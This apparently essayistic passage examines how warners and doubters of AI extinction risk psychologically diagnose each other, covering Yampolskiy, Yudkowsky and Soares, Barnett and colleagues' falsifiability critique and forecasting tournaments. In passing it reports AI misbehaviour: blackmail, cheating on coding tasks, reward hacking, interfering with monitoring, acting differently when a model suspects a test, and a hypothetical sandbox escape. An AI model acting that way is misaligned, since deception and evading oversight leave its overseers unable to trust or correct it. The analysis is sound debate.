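The comparison put the blog comments at a disadvantage, however. The survey had linked sceptics with people who think the moon landings were faked, but it did not mention the doctoral students, who were being paid to write calmly about its methods. Anger probably explains some of the difference. The researchers could have found out how much by collecting comments from supporters of climate science on a paper that insulted them.

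Lewandowsky and colleagues also didn't ask the raters to judge self-sealing, "no accident" or the criterion added during the coding, because nobody can judge these from a single comment without its context. This was reasonable, but the researchers had relied mainly on self-sealing to distinguish the suspicion about fake answers from ordinary criticism. Readers still have to rely on them and the co-authors who checked their work for that judgment.

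The first survey measured conspiracist thinking better, because it asked people about Princess Diana and the moon landings. If the researchers had asked the bloggers those questions, the answers would not have depended on who was right about the survey.

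## "AI risk denialism" and "AI anxiety": each side diagnoses the other

Climate scientists can answer doubters with more than a century of temperature records, but there are no such records for the claim that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity, because the machines that might do it do not exist yet. People who warn of this fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that is better than people at practically everything, and that nobody will be able to control it. Doubters think such machines are impossible, a long way off or controllable. Neither side can settle the matter by experiment, and both have put much effort into explaining what is wrong with the other's thinking.

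### Smoke under the door

In a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky asked how errors of judgement that psychologists had found in experiments might affect people's thinking about the end of the world. People who live on flood plains, for instance, tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody remembers an extinction, so people may discount that risk in the same way. People who hear good news about a technology's benefits also tend to lower their estimate of its risks, even when the news has no bearing on the risks. Yudkowsky admitted to something similar. He had at first expected AI to do more good than any other technology, and had not worried about it at all.

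The most useful of his examples is an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room. Of the people who were alone in the room, 75% went out to report it, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two accomplices of the experimenters, who ignored the smoke even when the room grew hazy. People who are unsure check how others are reacting, and since everyone tries to appear composed while doing so, a whole group can conclude that nothing is wrong.

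This helps us judge how much evidence another person's calm provides. People who were alone with the smoke stayed put 25% of the time, so a lone person staying in her chair is some evidence that there is no smoke. People in calm company stayed put 90% of the time, so their staying is almost no evidence. The experimenters made the smoke themselves, so someone warning about AI can use these figures without assuming anything about AI. But the figures come from a brief emergency, while people have been arguing about AI for years. Alarm may also spread from person to person, and people who worry about AI tend to know others who do.

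Yudkowsky saw that some of the errors on his list could also mislead people who warn of catastrophe. People often find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to be true. In one experiment, professional analysts gave higher odds to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break with the United States than other analysts gave to the diplomatic break alone. The same error can make a detailed account of how AI kills everyone, or of why it won't, seem too likely. He also described research in which the students who knew most about politics were the most prone to pick holes in arguments they disliked. He told his readers that if all he had done was teach them another bias to accuse people of, he had harmed them.

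Near the end of the chapter, he advised anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error to refute the opponent's factual errors first. "If there are no factual errors," he asked, "then what matters the psychology?" We can learn how often asteroids strike only from astronomy and the historical record, even if a critic calls a novel about a strike a symptom of the author's inability to cope with modern technology.

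This is good advice, and close to Lewis's rule about the man and his bank account. But it is very hard to follow here, because you need facts about superintelligence before you can show that someone is wrong about it. Followed strictly, the advice would rule out much of what both sides have since written about each other.

### Who counts as an expert

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, took these steps in the opposite order. He first sorted the sceptics into types and looked for the root causes of their scepticism, then turned to their arguments.

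Critics had given him some provocation. His introduction lists dozens of names they had called people like him or their ideas, including "technopanic", "paranoid" and "crypto-religious". He was more polite, and insisted that the sceptics were very smart, ethical people who had made a great mistake.

Most of his explanations are testable, though he does not say how to test them. The right-hand column of the table describes people whose doubt each explanation would not account for.

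| Type of sceptic | Yampolskiy's explanation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | They have no training in the subject | A doubter trained in AI safety |
| Wrong experts | They know about AI but not about AI safety | A doubter trained in AI safety |
| Professional sceptics | They are disposed to question everything | A doubter who readily accepts other warnings |
| Ignorant of the literature | They have not read the main books and papers | A doubter who has read them |
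| Sceptics of a straw man | They have met only weak arguments, or misunderstood strong ones | A doubter who can state the strong arguments correctly |
| Conflicted or biased | Their careers depend on AI, or the idea of superintelligence hurts their self-esteem | A doubter with no such stake |

Even the self-esteem explanation, which Yampolskiy takes from the risk researcher Seth Baum, is testable. Baum suggests that people accept threatening information more readily when they feel secure in their own worth. An experimenter could boost the self-esteem of half of a group of doubters, show everyone the case for AI risk, and see whether the boosted half find it more convincing. If they don't, that would be evidence against the explanation.

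Together, though, the rows on non-experts and wrong experts disqualify nearly everybody outside AI safety. Yampolskiy defends this by saying that we don't ask business executives about cancer, and that an expert on cement need not know where to put the emergency exits. But a specialist in emergency exits can study real fires, while nobody has studied a real superintelligence. Many people also go into AI safety because they are already worried, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than agreement among cancer doctors. Yampolskiy also applies the standard unevenly, because he passes on advice to mention Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and Bill Gates, a business executive, when explaining the danger to a general audience.

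He is more persuasive when he addresses the arguments. He sorts about three dozen objections into six classes and briefly answers most of them on their merits. For instance, he answers people who would simply switch off a dangerous AI by saying that computer viruses are already a crude kind of harmful AI, and nobody can simply switch them off.

But Yampolskiy labels one class "biased objections". One of these is that AI safety researchers don't write code, though he similarly complains that his opponents are the wrong experts. Another is that most AI researchers are not worried. He answers that this misrepresents their views and is irrelevant anyway, since 2 + 2 would not be 5 even if every mathematician thought so.

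When the paper first appeared as a preprint, a commenter on an online forum pointed out that Yampolskiy had defined denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. He thus counted expert disagreement against deniers but not against himself, though most researchers disagreed with him. He could reply that only a consensus of specialists counts, but he had already excluded nearly everyone who might disagree from that group.

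He adapted his definition of denial from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial, but rightly acknowledged that the comparison has limits. He wrote that denying the risks of existing AI systems is pure denialism, but that doubt about future superintelligence is reasonably called scepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. If so, "denial" is the wrong word for doubting that AI will cause human extinction.

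He did not quite keep to this. Later in the paper he called the legitimacy of the risk undeniable, and wrote that a sharp mind could hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. A warner could use that remark to dismiss any doubter as either poorly read or not sharp enough. Someone could also test it as a prediction by giving the literature to sharp minds and agreeing in advance to accept the result. Yampolskiy came close to proposing such a test. He admitted that he stood to benefit if AI safety flourished, and suggested letting juries of scientists from other fields weigh the evidence.

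In a second survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) returned to diagnosis and sorted the sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". They reply to the arguments, but all their categories are types of mistake, so a sceptic who turns out to be right fits none of them. They also hoped to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", although they said elsewhere that they could not in good faith comment on whether a sceptic had an ulterior motive.

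Under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion", they cite Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who put the chance of things going well by default at 90%, leaving a 10% chance of things going badly. In September 2026, as Philip Ball recounts in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The two men were not estimating quite the same thing, but their figures were similar, so it is odd that Shah was listed in a catalogue of illusions while Hubinger became famous for raising the alarm.

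### Agreeing is not enough

Yampolskiy drew again on the writing on climate when he wrote that denial of AI risk is often implicit, as when people accept the science but fail to come to terms with it or act on it. Implicit denial does occur in ordinary life. A man who agrees that he should see a doctor about his chest pains, but never makes the appointment, may not have taken in what he agreed to.

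As a charge against people in general, however, it is hard to escape. Someone who rejects the warning is a denier, someone who accepts it and carries on as before is an implicit denier, and only someone who accepts it and acts is neither. This is less of a trap than Freud's treatment of his patients, because people can escape the charge by acting, but Yampolskiy doesn't say what kind of action is needed or how much. A schoolteacher who believes that AI may kill everyone may feel as powerless as Fiske's respondents did about nuclear war. Even officials may not have enough power. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares write that various officials in Washington agree with them but can't solve the problem unless far more officials get involved.

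The charge works better against people who can act, especially those building AI. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at between 10 and 25%, and added that this left a 75 to 90% chance of everything going fine. They point out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower estimate of 10% is ten thousand times that limit.

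Yudkowsky and Soares offer several explanations for such calm. People in the industry trade estimates of doom so often that they have got used to them. Founding a company selects for optimists, and clever engineers fall in love with their own solutions. The two also suspect that many executives don't quite believe what they are saying, because they show none of the grief or horror that would normally go with it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "missing mood", a phrase they take from the economist Bryan Caplan.

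This diagnosis has an advantage over Yampolskiy's because it does not require the forecast to be true. If a man says his work has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe for civilization, and cheerfully goes back to it, his behaviour needs explaining even if he has the odds wrong. He may have a defect of imagination, but he may instead think that a rival would do the same work less carefully, or expect to survive the catastrophe. The philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that technology executives may overrate the protection their fortunes and bunkers give them.

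The explanations also conflict. An executive whose estimate is too low because he is an optimist presumably believes it, whereas one who mentions doom to sound visionary does not. If a critic can choose between these explanations after hearing an executive's estimate, hardly any estimate would avoid both. But Yudkowsky and Soares do say that someone who really believed in the danger would grieve, call the risk unacceptable and try desperately to do something about it. In September 2026, according to The Irish Times, Amodei warned that a swarm of AIs could be capable of taking over the entire internet within a year, and his rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed calls to slow the pace of development. These statements fall well short of desperation, but anyone who took the earlier calm as evidence of disbelief ought to count them as some evidence of belief.

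Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful about experts who reject the danger outright. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, they tell readers to assess the arguments for themselves and to treat any explanation of the disagreement as "an afterthought", much as Yudkowsky advised in 2008. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are alarmed and Yann LeCun is dismissive. Yudkowsky and Soares explain such a split as a sign that the field is immature, which could be true even if LeCun is right about the danger.

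The book itself is less restrained. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes its claim that scientists "are in denial about how hard the alignment problem is". The alignment problem is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Whether the scientists are in denial depends on how hard that problem is, and they think it is easier than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

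### Who gave the robot a knife?

The doubters have diagnoses of their own. The best known is in *AI Anxiety*, a 2017 paper by Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo. They trace much of the fear of AI to "sociotechnical blindness", which means thinking only about AI programs and forgetting the people and institutions without which the programs do nothing. A trading program, for example, affects the world because people connect it to a stock exchange and care about the money. Johnson and Verdicchio compare a future in which AI runs without human beings to a stock exchange where bots go on trading after the investors and companies have gone.

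Johnson and Verdicchio also blame a confusion between a machine's autonomy and a person's, and a habit of imagining the end of a long development without considering the steps that lead there. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that becomes a killer because it can't win games if somebody unplugs it. In response, they ask who gave the robot the knife.

Yampolskiy included both "AI anxiety" and "sociotechnical blindness" in his collection of insults. This was a little unfair, because Johnson and Verdicchio mostly argue about what the frightening scenarios leave out, which readers can check against the scenarios. But their argument proves less than they suggest. People would have to design, pay for and connect any dangerous machine, but that does not mean they could still stop it afterwards. Those who call for a halt to AI development already assume that people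 decide what to build.

In their conclusion, Johnson and Verdicchio also warn that AI without adequate limits can go out of human control, and that switching it off will have greater consequences the more people depend on it. They call "fear and trepidation" justified, and want it aimed at the people who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough. They object mainly to what warners fear, rather than how much they fear it. Sociotechnical blindness began as an objection to the warners' argument, but psychologists have since put it into questionnaires as one dimension of a person's anxiety about AI.

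Ball's explanation in Prospect is harder to check. He writes that the public has been "groomed for years" to respond to such warnings with awe, and that the AI industry has come to believe its own myth about super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand. He thinks the real counterargument is about the framing, not the numbers or probabilities. But if Hubinger's number were right, it would hardly matter who had framed it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is more careful. It looks for a social pattern behind a long series of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilization. A nuclear war could still prove one of those predictions right, and the article grants that the reasoning behind each one has to be evaluated separately.

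Doubters also offer explanations for the AI companies' behaviour. The computer scientist Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that the more he talks to sources connected to the companies, the more he believes that commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares have also talked to people who run these companies, and they suspect that the leaders don't believe in those ideas deeply enough. The conduct, like Eatherly's hold-up, seems to fit either explanation.

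### Anders and the engineers

Robert Bellafiore, writing in Compact, applies Anders's diagnosis to AI. He notes that employees of the leading AI companies now warn that their own machines threaten humanity. Most people find this contrast jarring, even absurd, he says, but he thinks it would not have surprised Anders. An engineer might release an AI that turns against its creator, much as a pilot might drop a bomb while thinking only of his task.

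The comparison with Anders's pilot is weaker than it looks, because the pilot was thinking about the payments on his refrigerator, while Hubinger and Amodei have thought about the end of the world and publicly estimated its probability. They are more like the people Anders described who call out "I know, I know!" without really knowing, except that Hubinger and Amodei may really know.

Bellafiore's essay treats the Promethean gap as an ordinary human limit that used to be harmless, rather than as a moral defect. Like Anders, he proposes that people enlarge their moral imagination to include everyone on earth. He grants that this must seem ludicrous until it happens, since "only those who have made the leap" can comprehend what they have done. He applies this point to moral concern and does not use it to dismiss anyone's estimate of the risk, but someone warning of a catastrophe could misuse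 it by telling every doubter that they would understand once they agreed.

Bellafiore comes nearer to diagnosing doubters when he discusses techno-optimists who admit a new technology seems scary but say everyone will get used to it. He writes that Anders found exactly this possibility terrifying, because people would come to see even the atom bomb as another "normal technology". People do get used to dangerous things, but they also got used to anaesthetics and lifts, and were right to, so their getting used to AI won't tell us whether it is dangerous.

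### A public that says it is worried

Polls suggest that most people are alarmed about AI, at least when asked, though many of these writers assume they are not. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data reported that November, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

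It is hard to know how seriously people mean such answers. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from all causes, at 5%. Opinion may have shifted, or many people may call a small chance "somewhat likely". People can also be concerned about something they think probably won't happen. But most Americans now tell pollsters that a bad ending is possible, which fits poorly with the idea that modern people cannot conceive of one.

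The diagnosis has moved from people's beliefs to their behaviour. SmarterArticles describes a hypothetical reader who hears Hubinger's estimate on the news and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an editorial from the same autumn, blames "mass psychosis" and "the banality of risk", and compares the public to a smoker who knows the harm and keeps smoking. But no reader can protect humanity by giving up chatbots in the way a smoker can protect his own lungs by quitting. Someone may also sensibly think that today's chatbot is harmless and that its successors won't be.

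The psychology of risk can explain calm and alarm about AI equally well. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, leaves aside whether the risk estimates are reasonable and suggests that people underplay some risks because they respond mainly to salient, emotive dangers. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying that people tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones. Hammitt expects AI to cause great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. Both tendencies may be real, but a writer who picks whichever one suits the latest poll can explain any result, as Adler could explain a case he had never seen.

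Others blame the people giving the warnings. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that Hubinger mentioned human extinction as if it were a fun little factoid. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a chance of perhaps 20% that AI would, within a year, leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg thinks that Shlegeris and the report he was discussing buried the threat in dry qualifiers. A researcher could at least test this explanation by giving the same warning to different groups in different tones and seeing what they do about it.

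A warner who wants to diagnose the public now has to claim either that people who report concern don't really feel it, or that they feel it and should be doing more. The first claim requires some measure of feeling other than what people tell pollsters, and the second requires naming something useful they could do.

Human limits don't explain why a minority aren't concerned, since the other 73% have the same limits. Incentives don't explain the difference very well either. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) writes of the arguments for doom that "we have every incentive to disbelieve them". That is true, but the people who are concerned had the same incentive. Shariatmadari also notes that history is full of predicted catastrophes that never came, and people had just as much reason to want to disbelieve those.

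Some doubters may have learned from such false alarms. A reviewer at Bayesian Investor, discussing the same book, thinks more than half the reason for scepticism is that people expect technology to be overhyped, and calls it understandable to assume that AI will turn out like a typical technology. That assumption may be badly wrong, but it is a generalisation from experience, and someone warning about AI can answer it by showing how AI differs.

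Others have a definite view about the technology. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from the dangers the warners describe. Asked to choose between an AI and a virus that could each escape a laboratory and kill millions, he would worry about the virus. He can evidently imagine millions of deaths, so changing his mind will take arguments about AI and viruses.

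## The 2025 dispute over whether forecasts of AI doom can be tested

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence available today could count against the case for AI doom. They were replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they considered the closest thing to a standard statement of that case. They had a commercial interest in the answer because they had founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. Their essay begins by noting that their critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

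Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Companies train an AI by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that the network does slightly better at its task. Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives engineers little control over what the AI ends up wanting. They compare it with evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but also produced a love of ice cream that nobody could have expected. They think an AI's wants could be just as odd, and that once it was more powerful than people, it would kill them as a side effect of pursuing those wants.

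The forecast applies only if someone builds superintelligence, so decades of survival without it would not count against the forecast. Barnett and colleagues accept that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot produce a hostile superintelligence for inspection, but they ask for predictions about weaker systems. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". In the chapter with the book's main argument, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI named Mink, but effectively no experiments.

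### Alien or human

The book's online appendix does offer evidence from real systems. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares write that the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on it is distinctly human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Grok named itself after a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

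Both labels are too vague to settle much. People have done almost everything that an AI might do with a computer, so a theory of "human drives" could explain nearly any misdeed. "Alien" is little better if it covers behaviour that an AI could have picked up from its training text, most of which people wrote. An AI that kept abandoning its work to collect some meaningless string of characters would be a clearer case, but the essay does not specify what would count as alien.

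Human motives would not make an AI safe either. In the comments under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tristan Katz called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, since a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous if he wanted things that other people did not. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this was a different argument from the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and needed its own assessment. Both points seem right. Showing that AIs are not alien would not show that they are harmless, but it was fair for Barnett and colleagues to answer the book's argument.

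### A colleague's cookies

Most chatbots are friendly most of the time, and Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares are asking people to ignore this. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's assurances of friendliness are weak evidence, because its makers trained it until it gave them. They add that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of these would end badly if a powerful AI pursued them.

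The essay answers that one could say the same of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. She may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous. Nobody seriously suspects poison without some specific sign that she wants to kill people.

This is a good reply to the argument from counting goals. Training does not pick a goal at random, so a bad goal isn't necessarily likely just because most possible goals are bad. But people trust the colleague partly because they know how earlier plates of cookies turned out, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that had become too powerful to control. If a friendly AI and one only pretending to be friendly would behave identically today, seeing that behaviour should not change anyone's initial estimate of how likely each is.

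Barnett and colleagues also make two complaints that don't fit together well. They say that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. If the second complaint is right, the theory is testable and has done badly. Barnett and colleagues could answer that Yudkowsky and Soares keep rescuing the theory from contrary evidence, as they accuse the pair of doing when language models turned out to be friendly. But that would be a fault in how the pair defend the theory, which might still be falsifiable. Grünbaum made the same argument about psychoanalysis.

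### One try

The two sides disagree about whether anyone will be able to test the forecast in time. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become powerful gradually. They compare AI at the middle stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. AIs at that stage would show their faults while people could still correct them. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer in this way, and they say the same process made OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

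Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but that the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try". They don't think slow progress would help much. In their comparison, someone who enslaves young dragons will be roasted however slowly the dragons grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

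If there is a long middle stage, it will supply tests of the forecast. Otherwise, the decisive test will come too late for anyone to use the result. A doubter therefore can't count the lack of a decisive test against Yudkowsky and Soares, because their theory implies there would be none yet. The lack of one doesn't support them either, since people would also be waiting for a test if the theory were false.

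Readers can still examine the reasoning. Katz pointed out that early members of the human genus were smarter than other animals but not more powerful than all of them, until a further step in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* wreak havoc across the globe. AI could become powerful just as suddenly, even if its intelligence grew steadily.

In the essay's main technical argument, Barnett and colleagues say that gradient descent controls behaviour much more closely than evolution does, because it adjusts every number in the network, while evolution can shape only the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain. They compare training to an upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. A commenter objected that engineers write a fairly simple scoring rule, partly by guesswork, and leave gradient descent to set the numbers.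 The objection is fair, but it shows only that engineers have less control than the essay suggests, not that the AI will want odd things.

### The dog in the burning room

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, had already argued about falsifiability in 2023, under the post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*. The post proposed that OpenAI publicly stake its reputation on a testable claim about its ability to control its AI. It argued that a failure would alarm the public, while a success would be evidence that extreme measures were unnecessary. A commenter called 1a3orn replied that worried people did not need OpenAI's help, because they could make surprising predictions of their own about something other than human extinction.

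Another commenter, apparently the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that they already had. He said they had predicted about ten years earlier that AI with general, human-like abilities would arrive within their lifetimes, that it would act as an agent and not merely as a tool, and that companies would sacrifice safety in a race to build it. 1a3orn thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil deserved more credit for the broad forecasts. It seemed to 1a3orn that many claims more specific to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, were false, such as the idea that clever algorithms would matter more than computing power.

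Kokotajlo then turned to a meme about a dog in a burning room. Suppose some people predict that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter, and the dog will burn to death. Their forecast can be tested against the view that the fire will go out, but not against the view that the fire will grow and the dog will somehow survive, because both sides then expect to see the same things until the end. On this view, a forecast is falsifiable only relative to a rival forecast. If nothing yet observable could favour the doubter over the warner, the reverse is also true.

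1a3orn preferred the example of an asteroid. Before everybody moved into underground bunkers, people would want whoever predicted the impact to say where in the sky the asteroid would appear. 1a3orn believed MIRI was more than 99% sure of doom, and argued that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be that sure should also be able to predict something short of doom that other people don't expect. 1a3orn called the lack of such predictions an "immense red flag", even if doubters like LeCun are no better at making them.

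Kokotajlo is right about how to compare the two views. By Bayes's rule, an observation that both views make equally likely leaves their relative odds unchanged, so a doubter who expects exactly what the warner expects for the next ten years can't count those years as evidence against the warner. But 1a3orn is right about confidence in either view. If everything seen so far was equally likely on both views, it can't have made anyone 99% sure of doom, and that confidence must come from theory or from the starting estimate. The same is true of a doubter who is 99% sure that AI will be safe.

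How much someone who warns of a catastrophe should be able to predict depends on what they claim to know. An astronomer who has calculated that an asteroid will hit Earth should be able to give its position on any date before the impact. A doctor may be sure that an untreated patient will die but not know how he will feel on a given day, although she would usually expect him to get worse first. Yudkowsky and Soares are more like the doctor, since they say that nobody can predict what an AI will want, but they should still expect some warning signs before the catastrophe.

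### Who profits from the answer

Many replies to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* were about money. Nick Laing wrote that he found it hard to read the essay in good faith because its authors' business was speeding up AI. Bouchard replied that the suspicion applied to both sides, because MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and both might lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was low. Thomas Kwa thought that these salaries were unremarkable for the AI industry, but that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

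Barnett agreed that he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky, but said he had been arguing against the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before he intended to start an AI company. Yudkowsky wrote that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, first in 2001, when he told its main backer, who had been paying for rapid progress in AI, that safety might need work too. These histories are better evidence about motives than the salaries are, because someone who held a view before he could profit from it probably had another reason for holding it. But he can still come to depend on a view he first reached honestly.

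*You Better Mechanize*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that Besiroglu and Erdil used to work at Epoch AI, which he describes as an AI safety organisation, and that many people were unhappy about the change. None of this is evidence about whether training an AI by gradient descent gives it alien wants. Bouchard regretted that hardly anyone had discussed the essay's substance.

Barnett and colleagues also diagnose their opponents. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology because it relies on parables and long chains of reasoning about beings that do not exist. Readers can check that description against the book. But in one of their essay's headings, they also claim that the two use unfalsifiable theories to "mask their lack of evidence", and they give no reason to think that Yudkowsky and Soares are hiding anything.

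### What tests on weaker systems could show

Neither the essay by Barnett and colleagues nor the passages it quotes contain precise predictions about weaker systems, so readers have to work out from the arguments what each side should expect.

Both sides of the dispute should expect AIs to misbehave sometimes. Yudkowsky and Soares think training makes AIs only mostly helpful, and the essay by Barnett and colleagues lists reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted, among the plausible risks. A commenter on the essay recalled a 1998 paper in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Anyone who knew such examples could have predicted that later AIs would misbehave, so the list of misbehaviour in the book's appendix does little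 to favour either side. The list also means little unless we know how many tasks the AIs completed without trouble.

The weakened monitoring is more awkward for Barnett and colleagues than the rest is. They expect AI to become safe because people will notice its faults and correct them. An agent that interferes with monitoring makes its faults harder to notice, although OpenAI did notice in this case.

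Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find faults and patch them, so they would predict a falling rate of misbehaviour. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company tests a model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine an AI, and the model uses files from outside the sandbox in 40% of scenarios. The company's next model does so in only 3%. This fall would fit Barnett and colleagues' view, but the earlier 40% would fit it less well, because they wrote that harmful behaviour in AIs was rare.

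Yudkowsky and Soares could also predict the fall. They hold that training can remove a visible fault without changing what the AI wants, which implies that a model might behave well when it expects a test and worse when it does not. Barnett and colleagues should expect little difference between the two cases. The 3% alone could not settle this, because models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, and the second model might have behaved well for that reason.

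| Possible observation | Barnett and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares | Evidence the essay discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs sometimes misbehave | Expect it | Expect it | The six kinds of misbehaviour |
| A known fault becomes rarer in later models | Expect it, because developers fix faults | Can accept it, because training hides faults | OpenAI's models became more controllable |
| A model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test | Expect little difference | Expect a difference | None |
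| People survive an AI that nobody can stop | Expect it, after enough correction | Expect everyone to die | None, because nobody has built one |

A fall from 40% to 3% would give the doubters a little support. If Barnett and colleagues would have given a fall this large an 80% chance, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have given it 60%, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should raise the probability of the first from 50% to 57%.

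The third row would be a better test, but only if both sides agreed on it beforehand. Otherwise a warner could treat every misdeed as a sign of alien drives and every good result as a sign that the AI had realised it was being tested. Researchers can partly check the second explanation when models voice their suspicions. They could compare a model's behaviour when it voices suspicion with its behaviour when it doesn't, or its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Either comparison would be imperfect, since a model might suspect a test without saying so, but a large difference would be hard for Barnett and colleagues to explain.

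### Blind to what?

Calling someone blind implies that there is something he fails to see. Researchers who studied climate contrarians could point to the warming. Someone who calls doubters of AI doom blind can point to misbehaving AIs, but many doubters have seen those too and disagree about what they imply for superintelligence. Until someone finds evidence that favors one forecast over the other, calling doubters blind assumes the answer to the question in dispute, as does attributing the warnings to myth or anxiety.

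Doubters can still be unreasonable even if the forecast of doom is untested. Some conclude that AI will be safe because the forecast of doom is unfalsifiable, although nobody has tested the forecast of safety either. Others find a reason to dismiss each new piece of evidence. In a comment on the essay, one defender of the warners complained that when researchers produce a worrying behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial, although the researchers only meant to show that it could happen. If the same people then dismiss a real incident as a glitch, it is fair to ask what evidence they would accept.

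Barnett and colleagues have partly answered that question by asking for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems. Suppose future models broke out of their sandboxes far more often when they did not suspect they were being tested. If the three replied that people also behave worse when nobody is watching, and did not change their estimate of the danger, they would be doing what they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing.

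## Forecasters who debated AI risk at length and still disagreed

One common diagnosis of people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity is that they have never looked at the arguments for the danger. Researchers can test this, because if it is true, the doubt should shrink once people look at those arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice had doubters spend weeks or months debating people who accept them.

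Many of the doubters were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They suit the test well because most were not AI specialists, so they had plenty to learn, and they had shown they could weigh evidence on other subjects.

### The 2022 tournament

The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate. Scott Alexander described the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, writing that the experts would supply knowledge, the superforecasters would supply skill, and together they ought to converge.

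The AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI after debating it. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, a broader category, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher odds than superforecasters for extinction from other causes, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI.

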